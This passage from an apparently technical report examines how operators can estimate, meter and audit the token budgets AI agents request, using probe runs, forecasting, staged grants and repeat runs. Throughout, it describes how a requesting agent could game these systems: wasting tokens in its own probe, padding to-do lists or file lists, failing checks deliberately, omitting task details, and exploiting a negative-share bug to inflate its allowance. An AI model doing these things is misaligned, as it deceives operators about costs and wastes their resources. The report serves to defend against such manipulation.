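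Random weights help more if the agent dislikes risk. In the model of Björkegren and colleagues, uncertainty about the weights reduces manipulation by risk-averse people but has no effect on the average behaviour of others. It is an open question whether current AI agents behave as if they were risk-averse when they request a budget, and an operator probably shouldn't assume that they do.

Randomness is more useful at a sharp cutoff. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that random decisions in a yes-or-no problem can improve accuracy and reduce the resources spent on manipulation. With the earlier approval limit of 1 million tokens, an agent with an estimate of 1.05 million can avoid review by lowering it by just over 50,000. If the chance of passing instead falls steadily from 100 percent at 0.9 million to zero at 1.1 million, the same reduction raises that chance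 only from 25 to 50 percent. The drawback is that some requests below 1 million go to a reviewer and some above it don't. The operator also has to draw only once per task, or the agent could resubmit its request until it passes.

### Features that cause the cost

Another proposal is to give weight only to features that cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a loan. An applicant's income may directly affect whether they repay, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on something the bank can't see, such as social background. An applicant who gets another qualification because the bank rewards education may therefore be no more likely to repay, whereas one who earns more because the bank rewards income also becomes a better borrower.

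Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier based only on causal features makes no errors after applicants respond. The unseen factor must make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range of the causal features, and applicants must be willing to change enough to leave that range. The classifier sets a demanding standard, and the applicants it initially rejects improve until they meet it. The classifier remains accurate if applicants become more willing to change. The researchers tested their theory on synthetic data.

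This result means that restricting a cost estimator to causal features can lead an agent to inflate the actual cost instead of only the estimate, which is harder to detect. When an agent changes a cause of the cost, the cost itself changes. Suppose the estimator gives weight to the number of files that the agent actually edits. An agent that wants a larger budget edits more files and uses more tokens, so the estimate turns out to be accurate. Although a bank wants its applicants to raise their incomes, an operator doesn't want its agents to make bugs more expensive to fix.

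The restriction still makes manipulation harder, because the agent has to do extra work instead of adding names to a list. But the operator is best protected when the agent can't change the feature at all.

| Feature | Does it affect the cost of the task? | Can the agent change it? | Likely result of a high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files listed in the plan | No | Yes, by writing | Estimate inflation |
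| Difficulty label chosen by the agent | No | Yes, by writing | Estimate inflation |
| Files edited during the work | Yes | Yes, by working | Cost inflation |
| Thinking effort, fixed by the operator | Yes | No | Neither |
| Size of the codebase before the request | Probably | No, unless earlier jobs enlarged it | Little of either |

Dropping the other features makes the estimator less accurate on honest requests. If the dropped features explained a share R² of the variation that the remaining ones leave unexplained, the typical error rises by a factor of

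1 / √(1 − R²)

That increase is 12 percent with an R² of 0.2 and 41 percent with an R² of 0.5. An honest agent's file list could well be worth that much, because the agent has looked at the code and the estimator hasn't. An operator can avoid most of this loss by producing the list itself, for example with a program that traces which files the failing tests run through. Counting the files then takes computing time, and the agent can change the count only by changing the code or the tests.

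## Estimators that measure the work instead of reading about it

A program that traces the failing tests measures one feature of a task. An operator can also measure the cost directly by having an agent do some or all of the work. The requesting agent's documents then matter less, but the requesting agent may still be able to influence the work that the operator measures.

### Probe runs

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal used probe runs to predict what five bug fixes would cost in different configurations, each a description combined with a level of thinking effort. His predictor learns a cost pattern from four of the tasks, which gives the usual ratio between the costs of any two configurations. It can't learn the cost level of the fifth task this way, and levels differed widely. The median run cost $0.11 on one task and $1.16 on another. A probe in one configuration measures the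 level, and the pattern supplies the rest:

predicted cost = cost of the probe × usual ratio of the target's cost to the probe's

The probes used the full description at low effort, and a run at maximum effort used 4.8 times as many tokens on average. If a probe of the bug fix from the earlier example uses 0.25 million tokens, the predicted use at maximum effort is 1.2 million.

| Probe runs | Cost of the probes | Median error | Predictions within 50% | Factor that covers 90% of configurations |
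|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 161% | 25% | Not given |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first probe. Ten probes average out most of the variation between runs, but they can't correct the estimate for a task whose cost rises with effort differently from the average. Going from low to maximum effort multiplied the cost by 3.6 on one task and by 6.5 on another. Applying the average factor of 4.8 to a perfectly measured low-effort cost would still give an estimate 33 percent too high for the first task and 26 percent too low for the second.

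The factors in the last column cover a configuration's average cost. Single runs vary around that average, so covering 90 percent of runs after one probe would take a factor of about 2.1. For the bug fix, that factor gives a ceiling of 2.5 million tokens, so the agent would receive the full 2 million it asked for. A probe therefore mainly protects an operator against estimates that are wrong by a large factor.

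The 161 percent figure probably exaggerates how much a probe would help an operator with a long record, because Smékal's prediction without a probe used only four other tasks, all run with one model. When Ouyang and colleagues used the median of past runs as the estimate for 144 SWE-bench tasks, the average error was 38 percent of the average cost. The two studies measured error differently, and Ouyang and colleagues kept the configuration fixed, but the gap between 161 and 38 percent is large.

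Smékal's probes were also complete attempts at the fix. On four of the five tasks, at least 98 percent of all runs succeeded, so a low-budget probe would usually have fixed the bug. An operator should therefore test the probe's result before granting a larger budget. The larger budget matters most when the probe fails, and these five tasks provide little evidence about such cases.

### Who runs the probe

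If the requesting agent runs its own probe, it can raise the estimate by wasting tokens. If it wastes 50,000 tokens in the probe of the bug fix, the probe uses 0.3 million tokens instead of 0.25 million, and the estimate rises by the same 20 percent, from 1.2 million to 1.44 million. Each wasted token adds 4.8 tokens to the estimate, whereas a token wasted on an ordinary job adds at most one token in total to later estimates. The operator would struggle to notice, because about one in four probes run without deliberate waste uses at least 20 percent more tokens than is typical for its task.

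Another agent should therefore run the probe, and its own budget should not depend on the result. For the bug fix, the probe uses 0.25 million tokens, or 21 percent of what the work uses at maximum effort. If the task needs only low effort, the probe uses as many tokens as the task. The probe delays the work by one short run. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's median run on SWE-bench issues took about two minutes.

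As with pooled records, the operator needs a conversion factor if the runner uses a different model from the requester, but a runner that is a copy of the requester shares any wasteful habits the requester has.

The requester can also influence an independent probe through the description. Removing the acceptance scenarios increased the number of turns by 20.1 percent at low effort, 4.5 percent at high effort and 2.1 percent at maximum effort. If the agent leaves out the scenarios and the operator assumes that the description is complete, a low-effort probe's estimate could therefore rise by about a fifth while the cost of the real, more expensive run hardly changes. The operator can avoid this by giving the runner the user's original report and the output of the failing tests. The runner also needs a copy of the code from before the requester began to edit it.

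### Forecasts that follow the work

A forecast during execution doesn't require an extra run. Ouyang and colleagues call their predictor TokenCast. It divides a run into segments of one or more model calls and describes each segment by three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth of the agent's working text g, and a remainder b. If the segment starts with an input of L tokens, it costs

nL + b

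The remainder covers the agent's replies and the text added within the segment. In one recorded run, a model answered a question about a long document in six calls, starting with 129,714 input tokens. Six times that is 778,284, and the remainder was only 9,181, for a total of 787,465 tokens.

When segment B follows segment A, each of B's calls also reads the text that A added. The combined remainder is therefore

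b_A + b_B + n_B g_A

This last term is why early reading is expensive. An unnecessary file of 5,000 tokens costs 100,000 tokens if 20 calls follow it.

TokenCast uses decision trees fitted to finished runs to forecast the three numbers for the rest of the task. Other trees forecast the remaining cost directly, and a final model combines the two forecasts. After each call, the operator adds the combined forecast to the metered use so far. Updating the forecast after every call took 33 milliseconds of computing time per run and required no extra model calls.

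Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six agent models. For GPT-5.4 on software issues, TokenCast's average error fell from 144,000 tokens to 80,000 as runs progressed, but much of that drop came from having less work left to forecast. As a share of the tokens still to come, the error fell only from 30 to 28 percent. TokenCast also did badly on task types missing from its training data, where its error during a run was 47 percent larger than that of the agents' own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15 percent smaller than theirs.

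The requesting agent controls some of the estimator's inputs. Ouyang and colleagues highlight three features as most important once a call is complete: the input length of the last call, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls without progress. The agent writes the to-do list, and updating it counts as progress even if the agent did no work. These features carry the same risk as the file list in a plan. An operator could instead count how many previously failing tests now pass.

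A failed check also changes the forecast. In one repair of a Python library, the forecast rose from 195,000 tokens to 282,000 after the agent tried and failed to reproduce the bug. It fell to 252,000 once a workaround succeeded, and the run used 243,000 in total. That failure was genuine, and the revised forecast was more accurate. But an agent that wanted a larger budget could fail checks deliberately, and if it then spent the extra tokens, that would be cost inflation.

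The agent can also inflate the forecast with text it won't keep. If the agent reads the 5,000-token file and then starts a fresh run without it, the forecast may already include 100,000 tokens of rereading that never happens. An operator should therefore redo the forecast whenever the agent clears its working text.

### Releasing the budget in stages

If the estimator updates its forecast as the work proceeds, the operator can release the budget in stages. This limits how much an agent can receive before the operator has seen any work, but the result depends on how spending in one stage affects the next.

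Suppose the operator scales up the spending so far. If the agent has used u tokens to do a fraction p of the work, the forecast for the rest is

u(1 − p) / p

A token wasted after a quarter of the work therefore raises the forecast by three tokens, while one wasted after three quarters raises it by only a third of a token. TokenCast uses more evidence than this simple rule, but it was trained on runs in which heavy early use often meant a hard task, so early waste probably raises its forecast too.

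An agent that spends everything it receives at each stage can inflate the next grant. Suppose the operator divides the bug fix into four equal stages and grants each one the average spending per stage so far, plus 25 percent. The first grant is 375,000 tokens, based on the correct estimate of 300,000. If the agent spends it all and does the same at each later stage, the next three grants are 469,000, 527,000 and 571,000. The agent receives 1.94 million tokens in total, compared with 1.5 million from a single grant with the same margin.

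A cap on the total prevents this. If the four stages together can't exceed 1.5 million tokens without a review, releasing the tokens gradually can only reduce what the agent receives. But an honest agent with an unexpectedly difficult bug also has to wait for the review, even when the forecast correctly shows that it needs more.

The operator should also top up the agent's balance instead of adding a full new grant each time. Suppose the agent wastes 60,000 tokens in the first quarter and then works frugally. Ignoring the safety margin, full grants would give it 110,000 tokens more than it needs for the other three quarters. If the operator subtracts the unspent balance from each new grant, the agent finishes with only 20,000 unused tokens, a third of what it wasted.

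Stages also need a program that enforces them. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that meters an agent's tokens and limits the length of its next response to what remains. When an agent hands work to a helper, the software subtracts the helper's share from the agent's allowance. An early version accepted negative shares, so an agent could increase its own allowance by assigning one to a helper. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a stricter method. Before a call starts, the software reserves the most that the call might use, and afterward it deducts the amount observed. If nobody can tell how much the call used, the software deducts the full reservation.

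Forecasts can also tell an operator when to stop a run. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven budgets and stopped each run once its metered use plus its forecast remaining use exceeded the budget. This used 21.3 percent fewer tokens on average than waiting for the run to reach its limit, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The saving was 35 percent under the tightest budget and 8 percent under the loosest. However, GPT-5.4 fixed the bug in only about two runs in five, so a run that reached its end hadn't necessarily succeeded. Because the runs were recorded, the agent also couldn't respond to the stopping rule. An agent that wants to keep working under such a rule gains from a low forecast, so the operator has to expect attempts to lower the forecast rather than raise it.

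### Repetition by a second agent

A meter can't show what a task would have cost without waste. An operator can estimate that by having a second agent redo a random sample of finished tasks from the same starting point. If the first agent's runs cost more on average, some of its spending was probably unnecessary.

A single comparison proves little. The typical spread of 1.34 in Smékal's repeated runs is a standard deviation of 0.293 in natural logarithms, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

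0.293 × √2 = 0.414

In about one honest pair in twenty, the first run therefore costs at least twice as much as the second.

Suppose the requesting agent pads every run by 20 percent, which is 0.182 in logarithms. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the number of pairs is

((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.414 / 0.182)² ≈ 32

With a 5 percent sample, the operator reaches 32 repeats after 640 finished tasks. If every task is like the bug fix, the agent will have wasted about 154 million tokens by then, and the repeats will have used 38 million. Reaching the earlier figure of 43 runs, which was based on slightly more variation, would take 860 tasks.

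The number of repeats needed doesn't depend on the sampling rate. An operator who repeats all of a new agent's first 32 tasks still uses 38 million tokens on repeats, but catches the padding after the agent has wasted only 8 million. The operator can then reduce the rate to 5 percent, but shouldn't stop repeating tasks, because the agent could start padding its runs later. The agent also mustn't know in advance which tasks the operator will repeat.

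Several problems can make the comparison misleading:

- The two runs may share a cause of waste. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) uses a separately written program to check recorded agent runs, but notes that both programs still depend on the same written specification. If the requester's description omits details and both agents work from it, both runs cost more and the comparison shows no padding.
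- The second agent may fail where the first succeeded. Failed runs tend to cost more, so the fairest comparison uses only tasks that both agents solved. If each solves 80 percent of tasks independently, the operator needs 50 repeats to get 32 usable pairs. The sample then also leaves out many of the hardest tasks, where padding may be largest.
- The records may not be comparable. In *Veritas* (2026), a proxy between the agent and the model records the tokens of each request, and an operator could use one such proxy for both agents. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) advises that a token total should include the share served from cache.

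Random sampling also works poorly against rare, large waste. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that re-running randomly chosen parts of a declared computing job is unlikely to catch deviations confined to a few places. Suppose an agent does 1,000 bug fixes and uses ten times the necessary tokens on five of them, wasting 54 million tokens. A 5 percent sample has a 77 percent chance of missing all five.

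The operator can also repeat the runs that the meter shows were most expensive, but it has to analyse those repeats separately, because a run that was unusually expensive by chance will usually be cheaper the second time, even if the agent was honest.

### Auditing the token count

Repetition relies on correct token counts. A commercial provider can overstate the number of hidden reasoning tokens, and it can also inflate its count for visible text, because a model can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a test for inflated counts of visible text, in which an outside auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities calculates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the returned text.

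The auditor starts with a score of 1. After each output, it multiplies the score by

1 + λE

where E is the reported count minus the expected count and λ is a small weight. It flags the provider if the score exceeds 20. With an honest provider, E averages zero, so the score doesn't tend to rise. As long as the multiplier never becomes negative, the chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is at most 5 percent.

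In the experiment with a Llama model, λ was 0.07. If the provider adds three tokens to every output, the score grows by 21 percent with each output and passes 20 after 16 outputs. If the provider adds one token, the score passes 20 after 45 outputs. Random variation makes some audits longer, but Artola Velasco and colleagues detected every dishonest policy they simulated within about 70 outputs. They also ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each of three small models and raised no false alarms.

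The test assumes that the auditor can see the model's probabilities and that the provider changes only how it divides the text into tokens, not the text itself. It therefore doesn't rely on evidence the provider could invent, but it requires an open model or privileged access to a closed one. It also checks only the token count. If an agent writes ten pages of pointless analysis and the provider counts the tokens correctly, the provider passes and the waste remains in the agent's record.

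The same scoring method could make repetition more practical. With a running score based on the difference between the two agents' costs, the operator could check after every repeat and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. An ordinary test applied after every repeat would raise more false alarms than intended, because each test is another chance to find a difference by luck. The running score would have to limit the effect of any single pair so that the multiplier stays positive.

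### Cost, delay and what the requester still controls

The table uses the bug fix with a true cost of 1.2 million tokens.

| Design | Extra cost | Delay | What the requesting agent still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by the requester | 0.25 million tokens (21%) | One short run before the grant | The probe's cost, and through it the whole estimate |
| Probe by another agent | 0.25 million tokens (21%) | One short run before the grant | The description and the code, unless the operator supplies them |
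| Forecast during the run | Almost nothing | None, but the first stage needs another estimate | Its early spending, its to-do list and some failures |
| Repetition of 5% of tasks | 60,000 tokens per task on average (5%) | None for the task, but about 640 tasks to detect 20% padding | Anything that raises the cost of both runs |
| Token-count audit | About seven rewritings of each audited text | Up to about 70 outputs | How much text it has the model write |

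Only a probe provides an estimate before the first grant. Running one is easiest to justify for work at maximum effort, or for a task that the operator expects to repeat many times in different configurations. For many small requests, repetition takes fewer resources because the operator doesn't have to test each task.

### Tasks that cannot be tried or repeated

An agent can't negotiate with the same supplier twice under the same conditions, and a second agent can't repair a live service that the first has already restored. A trial may also have effects that the operator can't reverse, such as messages sent to customers.

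Some of these tasks contain parts that an agent can try safely. Suppose an agent has to move 100 database tables to a new system. The operator can choose five at random and have another agent move copies of them. If token use varies by 50 percent from table to table, the average of the five will typically be within about 22 percent of the true average. Random selection prevents the requester from picking five difficult tables. Using another agent matters because if the requester moved the five tables itself, each token it wasted would raise the forecast for the other 95 by 19 tokens.

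After an outage, a second agent could repeat the diagnosis from saved logs. That would check part of the first agent's resource use, but the logs might not contain everything the first agent could have learned from the live system. In a negotiation, the other party's replies depend on what the agent writes, so a complete transcript doesn't show how many resources a more economical negotiation would have used.

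The operator can still meter such tasks and release their budgets in stages, but the harm from stopping halfway may outweigh the tokens saved. A half-moved database may be less useful than one the agent never touched. The operator should therefore reserve enough budget to finish an irreversible step before starting it, with a larger safety margin than for a bug fix.

When no one can test any part of the work, the operator can cap the budget at what the result is worth. For example, someone other than the requesting agent can establish from past sales that restoring a service an hour sooner saves $500. The cap limits the loss without relying on the agent's account of the work, though it doesn't show whether the repair should have cost $20 or $200.
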